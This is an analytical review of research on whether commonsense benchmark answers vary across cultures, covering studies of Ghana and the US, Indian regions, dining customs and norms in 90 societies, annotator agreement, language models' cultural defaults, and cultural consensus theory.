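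A total of 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers helped to build the new test, which is called AMAMMERe after the Akan word for culture. There were three steps:

1. People from each country wrote a correct answer and a tempting wrong answer to their own version of the question.
2. People from each country rated answers from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).
3. The researchers combined a high-rated and a low-rated answer from each country into a four-option question, and four to seven people from each country chose the best option.

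Ghanaians gave "a susu box" an average score of 5.0, the highest possible, as a place to keep coins, and Americans gave "a piggy bank" the same score. Susu is an informal way of saving in West Africa, and the box holds the money. The wrong options were a wishing well and an asanka, an earthenware bowl for grinding food.

The volunteers' suggestions brought the total to 225 questions. The researchers kept 175 and dropped the 50 that fell short of 75% agreement on the highest-rated answer in the final vote. Agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.78 among the Ghanaians and 0.86 among the Americans. If all four options were about equally popular overall, two Ghanaians would pick different options about 17% of the time, and two Americans about 11%. The paper does not make clear whether these figures include the 50 dropped questions, and leaving them out would make agreement look higher.

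Carelessness would not lead Ghanaians to agree on the susu box and Americans on the piggy bank. Acquaye and colleagues draw on cultural consensus theory, which treats the answer a group shares as the correct one for that group. By that standard, a Ghanaian can lose marks on an American-made benchmark for a correct answer that nearly everyone around them would give.

The study does not show how common such questions are, because the researchers selected for contrast twice. First, Acquaye looked for questions likely to cause disagreement, and the paper does not report how many she read to find 200. Then, when the two countries' favourite answers were similar, the researchers moved down the ratings until they found a pair that contrasted. Two groups with the same first choice could therefore end up with different "correct" answers, although the final vote would have caught some of these cases.

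Each group also answered a question about its own country. An American who knows Ghana might well choose the susu box for pesewas. The study shows that practices differ between the two countries, but it did not test whether people from one country would dispute an answer about the other.

Some of the differences are also a matter of emphasis. One question is how Kojo can make Bronya, the Ghanaian Christmas, feel more magical for his family. The Ghanaian answer is to provide enough food, drink and fun games, and the American answer is to decorate the tree and the house. Few Americans would object to food and games at Christmas. But in the sample surveys that the paper reproduces, the two groups rate different lists of answers, so the surveys don't show how acceptable each group would have found the other's favourite.

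The volunteers were mostly young. Many of the Ghanaians came from the region around Accra, the capital, and many of the Americans from the Northeast. The American group had more men, while the Ghanaian group was more balanced. Sex probably doesn't explain a preference for a susu box, but it could explain part of an apparent difference between countries on a question about cooking or childcare.

### Soup, tips and chopsticks

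*FORK* (Palta and Rudinger, 2023), the benchmark closest to the picnic dispute, contains 184 questions about eating customs, covering utensils, restaurant tips and general habits. Of these, 169 concern the United States, China, Japan or India. Each question has two options, one that fits American custom and one that fits another country's.

One question asks when people drink soup during a meal. The American answer is before the main dish and the Chinese answer is after it. FORK has three ways of asking:

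- **No country:** "While eating, when does one drink soup?"
- **A hint:** the same question about Cantonese seafood soup.
- **A named country:** the same question about eating in China or the United States.

Palta wrote the questions using web searches, blog posts and travel guides. Six colleagues then answered them, two each from the US, China and India. Kappa in the table measures agreement between two people and adjusts for chance agreement, much as alpha does.

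| Country | Questions | Agreement between the two colleagues | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58 | 100% | 1.0 |
| China | 66 | 97% | 0.93 |
| Japan | 28 | No Japanese colleague took part | |
| India | 17 | 76% | 0.52 |

The two Indian colleagues disagreed on four of the 17 questions because of tipping customs, which vary across India according to their feedback. The Chinese colleagues noted that some of the practices did not exist in their own regions but did in other parts of China. Their agreement was so high partly because they could evidently recognise a custom as Chinese without sharing it.

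Palta and Rudinger also point out an American habit in the early theory of scripts. Schank and Abelson's restaurant script includes leaving a tip, which is not customary in many other countries.

FORK shows that a question about a meal can have a different standard answer in Beijing and in Boston. It is less helpful for the wine dispute, which arose among people who all worked or studied in the United States. FORK has one correct answer per country, so its format cannot represent a disagreement between two Americans. Its answers also come from what writers tell visitors about a country, and travel writers have good reason to leave out exceptions.

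### Ninety societies and a public park

A few colleagues can confirm that a custom exists, but measuring how much countries differ requires a much larger sample. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies for *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. Participants rated the appropriateness of 150 combinations of 15 behaviours and 10 situations, such as laughing at a funeral or using a mobile phone in a library. One combination, eating in a public park, comes close to a picnic, although the survey did not ask what people would eat or drink there.

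Each person rated a random selection of the combinations on a six-point scale, and an average of about 54 people in each society rated each combination. The researchers found that societies differ in a fairly regular way. Societies where people put care and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity tend to be more permissive overall, especially about behaviour that others might call vulgar. They are less permissive, however, about behaviour that bothers other people in a particular setting.

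These norms also change. In the 26 societies that another team had surveyed about 20 years earlier, people had become more permissive in general but stricter about the most vulgar and inconsiderate behaviour. A gold label about manners can therefore go out of date, even in the country it came from.

A follow-up study makes it possible to estimate how much of the variation between people goes with their society. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared the survey with language models' estimates. To allow for chance, they split each society's respondents into two halves. Their figures before and after this correction imply that the SD of the society averages was about 1.1 times its true value. The rest is arithmetic with variances, which are squared SDs:

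- 1.1² is 1.21, so for every 1 unit of true variance between societies, chance added 0.21.
- The chance variance in an average of 54 people is the variance among individuals divided by 54. The variance among individuals in one society is therefore about 54 × 0.21, or 11 units.
- The society's share of the total is 1 ÷ (1 + 11), or about 8%.

Only about a tenth of the variation in ratings of a typical behaviour is associated with the rater's society. Some societies had far fewer than 54 raters, but the share would still be only 14% with an effective group size of 30.

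Even when country explains only a small share of the variation in answers, the gap between two countries can be large. For example, if 66% of people in one country and 34% in another called a behaviour appropriate, country would explain a tenth of the variation.

The estimate probably understates the role of culture, for two reasons. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants (61%) passed the attention check, and careless answers add to the variation within each society. Most participants were also students, with an average age of about 27, and students in different countries may have more in common than older people do. Eriksson and colleagues found in 2026 that averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full samples, but students made up about 70% of the typical sample, so the two sets of averages came largely from the same people.

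The survey also recorded each participant's age and gender, so it is a good source for comparing all three factors in the TG-CSR developers' explanation, at least for questions about manners.

### Five regions of India

National comparisons treat everyone in a country alike. Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026), in *Common to Whom?*, tested this assumption in India with a benchmark, INDICA. They wrote 611 questions on eight areas of everyday life, with help from GPT-4 and a standard list of topics anthropologists use to classify cultures. They recruited five people from each of five regions (North, South, East, West and Central India), all of whom had spent most of their lives in their region.

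All 25 people answered every question in their own words. Each question began with "In your region", so participants described what was usual around them and did not have to state their own preferences. This kind of wording tends to increase agreement, as the Stanford students' lists of routines showed.

A region had a consensus on a question if at least four of its five participants gave the same answer. The researchers kept 515 questions on which at least one region had a consensus. All five regions had a consensus on 132 of these, and they agreed with each other on 52 of the 132, or 39.4%. The researchers present this percentage as their headline result and conclude that cultural commonsense in India is largely regional. The 52 questions are about 10% of the 515 they kept.

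The full set of 611 gives a clearer picture:

| Result | Questions | Share of 611 |
|---|---|---|
| All five regions had a consensus and gave the same answer | 52 | 8.5% |
| All five regions had a consensus, but their answers differed | 80 | 13.1% |
| Only some regions had a consensus | 383 | 62.7% |
| No region had a consensus | 96 | 15.7% |

For most questions, then, people disagreed even within a region. Five people answered for each of five regions, and a consensus required at least four matching answers. They reached one in 1,630 of 3,055 cases, or 53%.

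This may be partly because people had to think of an answer themselves. Barsalou's students varied much more when they named things that float than when they rated a list of them. Someone who offers guests buttermilk may name it as the traditional drink and still agree that tea is just as typical.

The rates for each area of life also need care:

| Area | Questions kept | Same answer in all five regions | Share |
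|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic and transport | 53 | 12 | 22.6% |
| Education | 58 | 8 | 13.8% |
| Clothing and adornment | 59 | 8 | 13.6% |
| Communication | 47 | 6 | 12.8% |
| Personal relations | 86 | 9 | 10.5% |
| Finance | 53 | 4 | 7.5% |
| Food | 50 | 3 | 6.0% |
| Festivals and rituals | 109 | 2 | 1.8% |

The paper gives only the percentages and the number of questions in each area. The counts in the third column are the whole numbers that match these figures, and they add up to 52. The percentages are therefore shares of all the questions kept, so they should be compared with 10%, not 39.4%.

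A low rate of agreement can arise without any regional difference. One food question asks how people traditionally extract oil from seeds or nuts at home. Participants in the North and West agreed on crushing or pressing, and the other three regions had no consensus. The question lowers the agreement rate for food, although no region settled on a different method.

The order of the areas is still believable. Traffic rules are much the same across India, and participants in all five regions reported that tinted car windows are not allowed. Festivals differ by region. People in the South named Jallikattu, in which men try to hold on to a running bull, as a harvest festival game, while people in Central India named kite flying. Food is near the bottom, which fits the suspicion that a question about a picnic is more open to dispute than one about which side of the road to drive on.

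When two regions each had a consensus, they gave the same answer 60% to 68% of the time. North and Central India agreed most often, and South and East India least. The figure for all five regions is much lower, partly because more regions have to match.

### What five people per region can show

Five people are few, and the rule that four of them must agree is strict. This table imagines an India with no regional differences at all, in which the same share of people everywhere would give the most popular answer:

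| Share who give the popular answer | Chance that one region reaches a consensus on it | Chance that all five regions do |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 89% |
| 90% | 92% | 65% |
| 80% | 74% | 22% |
| 70% | 53% | 4% |
| 60% | 34% | 0.4% |

A custom that 80% of people follow in every part of the country would count as universal only about one time in five, so the 10% figure is weak evidence of regional differences.

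The 39.4% figure holds up better. In the imaginary India, when every region reached a consensus, it would almost always be the same one. In INDICA, the regions gave different answers to 80 of 132 questions, far too many for chance alone.

The number depends on how strictly the researchers matched answers, and a looser rule would show more agreement between India's regions. The researchers counted "silk" and "silk and cotton" as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. On the usual gift for new parents, they recorded "jewelry" for the North and "bangles" for the South, although bangles are jewellery. GPT-4o first judged the answers by a looser rule, and two of the researchers then reviewed its judgments. The paper's appendix reports this review for 106 questions on which each region had a consensus. GPT-4o found universal agreement on 75 of them (71%), and the researchers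 cut this to 49 (46%). The two reviewers never disagreed, so they evidently applied the strict rule consistently.

The same five people answered all 611 questions for their region, so anything unusual about them affects the whole set. East India had a consensus on the fewest questions, 276, and Madhusudan and colleagues suggest this is because the region is more internally diverse. One participant with uncommon habits could also lower the number, because the other four would then all have to agree to reach a consensus.

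Fatigue is another possibility. The questions came in 41 forms that took 20 to 67 minutes each, or about 14 to 46 hours per person. The participants also came from an English-language website for paid studies, and Madhusudan and colleagues note that villagers and people who don't speak English may live differently.

If all five people asked in one region name Durga Puja as the main festival and all five in another name Diwali, that is enough to show that the question has no single Indian answer. But five people are too few to establish how common a practice is in a region. If four of the five give the same answer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%.

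### Whose answers models give by default

When a question names no country or region, a language model usually answers without asking which one the writer had in mind, though a person could ask. Its answer shows whose customs it uses as the default.

Early tests found that models favored American answers. In 2023, six of the seven small models that Palta and Rudinger tested chose the American option more than half the time when FORK named no country. In 2024, Acquaye and colleagues found the same pattern with AMAMMERe. The best model they tested, Llama 3 70B, chose the American answer 69% of the time and the Ghanaian one 23% of the time. Without the question, given only the four options, it chose American and Ghanaian answers about equally often, at 42% each, so the wording of the Ghanaian answers did not explain the gap. When the question included Ghanaian names or places, the model chose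 the Ghanaian answer 60% of the time, but it did better on American questions, at 77%.

These models are obsolete, and the results for newer ones are more mixed. Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to rate the 150 behaviours without naming a society, then compared these ratings with the ones the same models gave for each of the 90 societies. The ratings for the United States were the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth.

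The default matched Americans' actual views less closely. When the researchers ranked the surveyed societies by closeness to each model's default, the United States came between 4th and 24th. The models seem to default to a version of American manners that differs from what Americans report.

Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, found that a model's cultural default can change with the topic. They gave models pictures and questions with no clue to the user's background. When asked to guess the user's country, the models mostly declined, but they named the United States most often. When they had to state a temperature or a distance, they mostly used metric units, which few Americans would use. They gave prices in dollars almost every time.

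Miao and colleagues also tested less clear-cut cases, such as whether 6 pm is "afternoon" or "evening". Qwen3-VL-32B, a Chinese model, changed its answers least when told that the user was Chinese and most when told that the user was American. This suggests that its default is closer to Chinese usage, but the differences were only a couple of percentage points and within the margin of error.

Within India, models favour answers from the Central and Northern regions. Madhusudan and colleagues took 79 questions on which at least three regions had different answers, and had eight models choose the most appropriate answer from options without regional labels. Most of the models dated from late 2025, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. A model choosing at random would pick each region about 20% of the time.

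| Region | Share of choices, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Central | 24.7% to 28.8% |
| North | 22.4% to 26.1% |
| South | 16.6% to 19.9% |
| East | 13.3% to 18.9% |
| West | 12.9% to 17.7% |

Madhusudan and colleagues attribute the lean to the large amount of Hindi text on the web and the influence of Hindi films. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than their significance tests suggest. They asked each question 30 times and treated the 2,370 answers as separate observations. If a model nearly always answers a question the same way, there are only about 79 independent observations, and the margin of error is up to nine percentage points either way. The eight models aren't eight independent tests either, since they all answered the same questions and probably learned from much of the same text.

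Part of the lean toward the North and Central regions may be reasonable. Suppose these two regions share one answer and the other three each have their own. A model asked about India as a whole might sensibly choose the shared answer, and the researchers would credit that choice to the North and Central regions. These two agree with each other more than any other pair does, so a model that always looked for the most widespread custom would appear to favour them.

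Naming the region did not seem to help much. Only 13% to 21% of the models' answers were fully correct, but another 61% to 75% were partly correct. Under the scoring rule, answers lost credit for any detail that was not in the official answer, even if it was true. In a sample of 100 partly correct answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 lost credit only for such added details. The low share of fully correct answers therefore mostly reflects how the rule treated extra detail.

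All this limits how useful models are for finding disputed questions. Eriksson and colleagues found that the models' estimates varied less than half as much across societies as the survey averages did. For a typical behaviour, the estimates correlated with the survey across societies at only 0.23 to 0.33. The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. A developer who asked one of them whether people abroad would answer a question differently would often be told that they wouldn't, especially if the question was about the mundane habits that commonsense benchmarks cover.

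### A country as a stand-in for a culture

Nearly all of these studies use a person's country or region to represent their culture. This is convenient because people can easily report where they live, but country and culture match poorly. Palta and Rudinger describe the relation between customs and countries as many-to-many. Canadians share many of the habits that FORK labels American, and Palta and Rudinger's Indian colleagues could not agree on how to tip.

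Even official standards can vary within a country. Miao and colleagues chose units of measurement because they expected each country to have one fixed system, but they had to leave the United Kingdom out of the questions about distance and room size, since people there use both metric and imperial units.

Regions have the same weakness on a smaller scale. INDICA's South India includes Tamil Nadu, Kerala, Karnataka, Andhra Pradesh and Telangana, whose people speak several different languages and celebrate different festivals. The region's recorded answer on when shops offer discounts is "Diwali & Pongal", but Pongal is mainly a Tamil festival. A single label for western India could mislead on a question about wine, because Gujarat has long prohibited alcohol while neighbouring Maharashtra allows it.

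Religion can matter more than country or region. A Muslim and a Hindu from the same street in Lucknow may give different answers about fasting, festival food and what to bring to a party, and each may share those answers with people a thousand miles away. Madhusudan and colleagues acknowledge that religion, caste, gender and city or village life could divide people within a region, but they did not analyze any of these. When a study reports only region, any difference in answers that comes from religion will look like a regional difference between two groups of five.

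Personal preferences also vary within each of these groups. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) contains scenes in which a local custom conflicts with what someone wants to do. At a meal in India, for example, a guest can wait for the host or start while the food is still hot. At a restaurant in the United States, a diner can leave a 15–20% tip or round up the bill to the nearest dollar.

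Borah and colleagues showed such scenes to people in five countries and asked whether the person should follow the custom. The answers depended mainly on the country where the scene was set. But people agreed with one another least when the scene was set in their own country, which the researchers interpret as a sign of variety within each culture.

Another explanation is that people judging a foreign custom know little beyond a general idea of the country, so they tend to give the same answer. When they judge a custom at home, they know the exceptions. An American may think of a cousin who never tips at a counter, or a friend who always leaves 25%, and must decide which is normal. The two explanations fit together, since there would be no exceptions if everyone in a country behaved alike. If both are right, benchmark developers who ask outsiders to check a question about another country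 may get agreement on an answer that local people would dispute.

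## Asking people to sort commonsense from cultural knowledge

Comparing answers from many countries and regions is slow and expensive. A cheaper approach is to show people a question and ask what kind of knowledge they would need to answer it. Developers could then label the cultural questions or set them aside without surveying people in each region. This works only if people mostly agree on how to sort the questions.

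### Sorting sentences by subject

Some of the TG-CSR developers ran an early sorting experiment in 2021, although none of its eight categories was culture or custom. The five annotators all worked in DARPA's research programme on machine commonsense, and four had a background in computer science. Each received a short description of every category with two to five example sentences. They scored the first 20 sentences separately, met to discuss the results, adjusted the scale and started again on all 200.

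The researchers counted a score of 3 or more out of 5 as placing a sentence in a category. They compared the annotators in pairs using balanced accuracy, which takes the share of one person's yeses that the other person matched and the share of their noes that the other matched, and averages the two. Random answers would score about 50%. Nearly every comparison came out below 70% for physical entities, sets, and "classes and instances", but very few did for time, space and events. For example, all five annotators placed "If a chicken lays an egg, then the chicken existed before the egg" under time and events.

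Some annotators saw little difference between the categories "sets" and "classes and instances", a confusion that better definitions might fix. They also found it hard to fit sentences about emotions and human preferences into any category. This is a bigger problem for questions about picnics and suitcases, which are largely about preferences. The annotators had talked through a tenth of the sentences beforehand, so people who had never met would probably have agreed less.

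Santos and colleagues hid the category names from the annotators, so the later TG-CSR labels can't show whether other people would have sorted that benchmark's questions the same way.

### Knowledge from experience and knowledge from books

Do, Li and colleagues (2024), in *What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?*, separated commonsense from what they call referenced knowledge, which a person could look up. Their instructions to annotators included contrasting examples such as these:

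| Commonsense | Referenced knowledge |
|---|---|
| Mountains are high | Mount Fuji is 3,776 metres high |
| A person at a funeral would be sad | California does not prohibit pistols |
| The weather is warm because it is sunny | The sun provides heat and light |

They also listed eight features, three of which point to commonsense: people usually learn the knowledge from their own experience, it concerns daily activities, and it rests on "mutual subjective belief". The other five point to referenced knowledge. For instance, schools teach it, it concerns a named place, or it comes from a law or convention.

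After three hours of training, three postgraduates who had each done at least a year of research on commonsense sorted 200 questions by type of knowledge. Half came from CommonsenseQA and half from its successor, CommonsenseQA 2.0, which uses yes-or-no questions. A week later they judged the features of each question. Their agreement on the type of knowledge, measured by kappa, was 0.70 for CommonsenseQA. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, the paper reports only that it was above 0.4.

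By majority vote, 27% (±9 percentage points) of the CommonsenseQA questions and 56% (±10 points) of the CommonsenseQA 2.0 questions needed referenced knowledge. One CommonsenseQA 2.0 question is whether electrons are smaller than mesons, which few people learn from everyday life.

A simple statistical model predicted the annotators' sorting from the features with 95% accuracy on CommonsenseQA and 85% on CommonsenseQA 2.0. But the researchers tested it on only a held-out fifth of each sample, so these figures mean 19 and 17 correct out of 20. Labeling every CommonsenseQA question as commonsense would be correct about 73% of the time.

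This distinction does not separate commonsense from culture. A Ghanaian learns about susu boxes at home, just as an American learns about piggy banks, so both count as commonsense. The funeral example counts as commonsense because nobody has written the etiquette down. By that test, a custom could become referenced knowledge when a guidebook prints it. Many of the tipping and soup customs in FORK would be referenced knowledge, because Palta partly relied on travel guides to write the questions.

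Personal habits, such as packing liquids separately, fit neither the commonsense nor the cultural label. They come from experience, which points to commonsense, but they aren't mutual beliefs, and the annotators had no third label for them.

### Marking examples from 136 language varieties

Some developers ask directly whether a question is cultural. For Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2025), in *Global PIQA*, more than 350 researchers contributed to a benchmark in the style of PIQA. The main part has questions that native speakers wrote in 136 language varieties. One of the lead authors, a native English speaker, then read machine translations of the questions and marked an example as culturally specific if any of these applied:

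- The people who wrote it had already marked it as cultural.
- It describes a particular holiday, tradition, saying or piece of folklore.
- Its answer probably varies by region, as with traffic rules and social norms.
- It contains a word that does not translate well into English, such as the name of a local dish or brand.

City names and ingredients with common English names, such as corn or rice, did not count. The researchers hoped the ingredient rule would stop the annotator from relying on stereotypes about who eats what. When a translation was too poor to follow, the annotator tended to mark the example as cultural.

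Chang and colleagues admit that cultural specificity is "fairly subjective and perspective-dependent". But only one person applied the guidelines, so there is no disagreement between annotators to show how subjective the labels are.

The annotator marked 40.8% of about 29,100 examples as culturally specific. The figure is 59.9% in the official set of 100 examples per language variety, because the researchers picked culturally specific examples first. In that set, the share is 13% for English and 100% for Tamil and Yoruba. Much of this gap probably reflects the writers' choice of topics, but the translation rule also makes English the standard. An English question about a hot dog contains no word that needs translating, but a Tamil question about an equally ordinary snack may well contain one.

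Only the rule about regions concerns whether people would answer differently. The researchers note that many of the marked examples mention something cultural but can be answered without knowing anything about it. A question can also depend on culture without mentioning anything cultural. For example, a question about taking wine to a picnic mentions no holiday or untranslatable word, so the annotator would mark it only after suspecting that the answer varies.

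A second part of the benchmark shows how easily writers can miss cultural assumptions that aren't apparent in English. Two native English speakers wrote 109 questions meant to be as "culturally agnostic" as possible, and other contributors checked translations into 131 language varieties. The team had to drop six questions. A question about melting or dissolving sugar didn't work because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Two more questions, on compass directions, failed only in Ekpeye, a Nigerian language that has no words for north, south, east and west.

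### Three native speakers for each of 500 questions

In *Gold vs. Translation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) measured how much annotators disagree with one another. They hired 15 professional annotators, three each for Danish, Estonian, Lithuanian, Norwegian and Swedish, and gave them 100 questions per language. Most of the questions came from school exams, citizenship tests and quizzes, so they test facts more than everyday judgment.

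A question was "culturally agnostic" only if it had no cultural, geographic or dialect cue, and "culturally sensitive" otherwise. Under this strict rule, one annotator highlighted the word for France in a Lithuanian question about Napoleonic rule there and marked the question as culturally sensitive.

| Language | Culturally sensitive by majority | All three annotators agreed | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
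| Danish | 97% | 84% | 0.25 |
| Estonian | 22% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Lithuanian | 66% | 80% | 0.72 |
| Norwegian | 75% | 65% | 0.44 |
| Swedish | 59% | 83% | 0.77 |

The Danish kappa is low mostly because the ratings were lopsided. The questions came from citizenship and residence tests, and 277 of the 300 ratings were "culturally sensitive". The Norwegian annotators did disagree more. Their questions came from a public broadcaster's quizzes, which mix Norwegian culture and geography with current affairs.

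With three annotators and two labels, all 500 questions were bound to have a majority label. The annotators also chose which kind of knowledge each question required, with cultural, regional, dialect and none as the options. All three chose the same kind for only 54% of the questions, and on 23 questions each chose a different one. They often agreed that a question needed local knowledge but disagreed on whether that knowledge was cultural or regional.

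Agreement was lower still on GlobalMMLU-Lite, an older set of 400 exam questions originally written in English. Its annotators all agreed on the kind of knowledge for only 36% of questions. That figure exaggerates the gap between the two studies, because most GlobalMMLU-Lite questions had four annotators instead of three, which makes unanimity harder. On average, 77% of annotators chose the most popular label, compared with 83% in the newer study.

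Thellmann and colleagues also had GPT-5.2 sort the questions. In early trials with GlobalMMLU-Lite, it missed cues that people had taken into account, such as American units and terms from Western philosophy. With revised instructions, it did roughly as well as another annotator would, matching the majority on 90.6% of the 500 newer questions. The annotators matched the majority about 93.5% of the time, but their own votes counted towards it.

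The researchers measured agreement using the annotators' original labels. GPT-5.2 later flagged possible problems for the annotators to reconsider, and using the labels from after that review would probably have made the annotators look more consistent.

### Norms labelled universal or specific

*SCOPEBENCH* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest agreement. It contains 3,323 social norms, some labelled as specific to one of 49 countries, such as the Chinese rule against standing chopsticks upright in a bowl of rice, and others labelled as universal, such as the ban on torture. Three annotators checked each label. They were unanimous on 98.6% to 100% of the country-specific norms, depending on the region, and on 93.0% of the universal ones. Of the 85 norms with a split vote, 68 were labelled universal.

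The split votes are concentrated among the universal norms, perhaps because an annotator needs only one exception to doubt that a norm is universal. Specific norms are easier to accept, because an annotator who knows one from home has little reason to look for it elsewhere. The annotators also differed. Researchers who knew the relevant country checked the specific norms, and people with broad cross-cultural backgrounds checked the universal ones.

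The study also uses the word "universal" in two senses. The questionnaire defined a universal norm as one that people broadly recognise and uphold across cultures, while the paper defines it as one that binds everyone, whatever their culture. Many of the universal norms come from human-rights treaties, including one on discrimination against women. An annotator could easily think that such a norm should bind everyone while knowing that many societies do not uphold it. Only the questionnaire's definition is relevant to commonsense, which depends on what people expect others to share.

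Language models differ widely in how often they label universal norms as specific. Llama 4 Scout did so for 0.2% of them and GPT-4.1 for 70%.

The annotators saw each norm with its source and an already assigned label, said whether they agreed with the label, and wrote two or three sentences explaining why. Showing annotators a label tends to raise agreement, because an annotator who is unsure can accept either label as reasonable. Suppose three annotators are undecided about a norm and would each call it universal half the time. If they choose labels themselves, all three will choose the same one 25% of the time. If they are shown the label "universal" and each accepts it 90% of the time, all three will accept it 73% of the time.

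Liang and colleagues also dropped 1,022 of 4,345 candidate norms because fewer than two of the three annotators confirmed the label. They describe these norms as too ambiguous for the annotators to agree on, but many were probably mislabelled. If all three annotators voted, at least two rejected the label of each dropped norm. And if most of these norms had been close calls, many others should have passed by two votes to one, but only 85 did.

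The unanimity figures leave out the dropped norms. Across all the candidates, the share on which the three annotators were unanimous could be anywhere from 75%, if every dropped norm had a split vote, to 98%, if they rejected every dropped label unanimously. The researchers released individual votes only for the norms they kept, so outsiders cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

In a sample of the dropped norms, the researchers found that the borderline cases were mostly about hospitality, respect for family and religious rules on food, where a widely held value takes a local form. Hosts almost everywhere want their guests to eat well, but whether a guest may politely refuse a second helping depends on the house and the country. Liang and colleagues see leaving such norms out as an advantage. That may be sensible for testing models, but it removes the norms that would show most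 clearly where people disagree.

Using only the text, two other annotators sorted 100 of the surviving norms, half universal and half specific. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.78. After a third person settled their disagreements, their answers matched the official labels 94% of the time.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the two groups of norms are easy to tell apart. Every norm the researchers classed as a custom, a religious rule or a point of etiquette is specific, while most of the social norms and laws are universal. Sorting by these types alone would be right about 95% of the time on an evenly divided sample, so the annotators may have needed to do little more than recognize which type each norm was.

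### How often two people draw the line differently

Kappa and unanimity are hard to compare, but both can be converted into the share of items that two annotators would sort differently. The figures based on kappa are approximate.

| What annotators did | Two annotators differ on |
|---|---|
| Confirmed or rejected a label, with rejected norms removed (Liang and colleagues) | 2% |
| Sorted surviving norms from scratch (Liang and colleagues) | 11% |
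| Sorted CommonsenseQA questions into commonsense and referenced (Do and colleagues) | 12% |
| Sorted local questions into culturally sensitive and agnostic (Thellmann and colleagues) | 13% |
| Chose among four kinds of knowledge for the same local questions (Thellmann and colleagues) | 32% |

When people label items from scratch with two labels to choose from, they disagree on roughly one item in eight or nine. The similarity of the figures is partly a coincidence, since the three studies used different definitions and material, and two of them had specially trained annotators. Untrained people sorting ordinary commonsense questions would probably disagree more often.

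Annotators also disagree when asked how cultural something is instead of whether it is cultural. For *XL-SafetyBench* (2026), two native speakers per country rated items from 1 to 5 for how specific or sensitive they were to that country. Their kappa was only about 0.5, even though this version of kappa treats close ratings as smaller disagreements. The same annotators agreed on 93% to 98% of yes-or-no checks, such as whether an item sounded natural, but nearly all the answers were yes.

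Sorting questions is therefore only a little more reliable than answering them. The TG-CSR annotators and the ComVE workers differed on 15% to 19% of their answers. A developer could settle some disputes by asking one annotator to remove the cultural questions, but a second annotator would remove a noticeably different set.

People sort commonsense from cultural knowledge most reliably in clear-cut cases, such as a statement about the order of events, a fact about a named place, a local festival or a ban on torture. They are much less reliable on preferences, hospitality, family and food. The picnic and the suitcase are in this second group. None of the schemes has a label for personal habit.

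Agreement also does not show that annotators are right. Three Americans might all say that keeping coins in a piggy bank is commonsense because none of them has seen a susu box. The Indian study by Madhusudan and colleagues avoided this problem by collecting answers from each region first, so its reviewers only had to compare them.

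## Can shared knowledge be separated from personal and cultural knowledge in theory?

Like the researchers in India, anthropologists often have to collect people's answers before looking for shared ones, because a newcomer to a village knows neither the right answers to local questions nor which villagers know them. Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, showed how to work out both from the agreement among people's answers alone. Their method, cultural consensus theory, guided the comparison of Ghana and the United States. The TG-CSR developers' idea was instead to look for commonsense in more general answers.

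### Working out the answers from agreement

Cultural consensus theory makes three main assumptions:

- Everyone in the group shares one set of correct answers, where "correct" means what the group holds to be true.
- People answer independently of one another.
- Each person has a fixed chance of knowing the answer, which is the same for every question. Romney and colleagues call this the person's cultural competence; "knowledge level" is a plainer name.

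In the simplest version, people who don't know an answer guess evenly among the options.

Suppose two people with knowledge levels a and b answer yes-or-no questions. Both know the answer with probability a × b, and then they always match. Otherwise at least one of them is guessing, so they match half the time:

match rate = ab + (1 − ab) ÷ 2

Doubling both sides and subtracting one gives

2 × match rate − 1 = ab

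So twice the match rate, minus one, is the product of the two knowledge levels. Here are the results for three people with levels of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5:

| Pair | Match rate | Product of levels |
|---|---|---|
| First and second | 78% | 0.56 |
| First and third | 70% | 0.40 |
| Second and third | 67.5% | 0.35 |

A researcher can calculate each person's level from the match rates alone. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives 0.56 × 0.40 ÷ 0.35 = 0.64, which is the square of the first person's level because the other two levels cancel out. The first person's level is therefore 0.8, the second's is 0.56 ÷ 0.8 = 0.7, and the third's is 0.40 ÷ 0.8 = 0.5. With more than three people, there are more equations than unknowns, so a computer finds the levels that fit best.

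The levels then determine how much each person's answer counts, whereas the majority votes behind most gold labels give everyone equal weight. If the first person says yes and the other two say no, the odds are about 1.9 to 1 in favour of no. But if the levels were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, the odds would be about 2.1 to 1 in favour of yes, because the best-informed person would outweigh the other two.

Romney and colleagues tested the method on 41 students who answered 40 true-or-false trivia questions. The students' knowledge levels, as estimated from agreement, correlated at 0.93 with those calculated from the real answers. The method recovered the right answer to every question but one, which it got wrong because most of the students thought that an actor named Burton had played Spartacus. The method identifies what a group believes, which in trivia can be wrong, whereas a question about picnics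 has no independent answer to check the group's belief against.

### Two groups with opposite answers

Now suppose that the people come from two groups, which hold opposite answers to a fraction f of the questions. On the other questions, twice the match rate minus one is still ab. On the disputed ones, two people from different groups never match when both know their own group's answer, and match half the time otherwise, so the result is −ab. Averaging over all the questions gives

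(1 − f) × ab − f × ab = (1 − 2f) × ab

Pairs from different groups therefore match less often than their knowledge levels would predict, while pairs from the same group match as before. The method can detect a second group from this difference.

To check whether people share a single culture, researchers put the products for all pairs of people in a square grid and calculate its eigenvalues, which measure how much of the pattern each underlying dimension explains. If people differ only in how much they know, one eigenvalue is large and the rest are small. A second group produces a second large eigenvalue. The usual test requires the first eigenvalue to be at least three times the second and nobody's estimated knowledge level to be negative. Some researchers require a ratio of four. In the trivia test, the ratio was about five.

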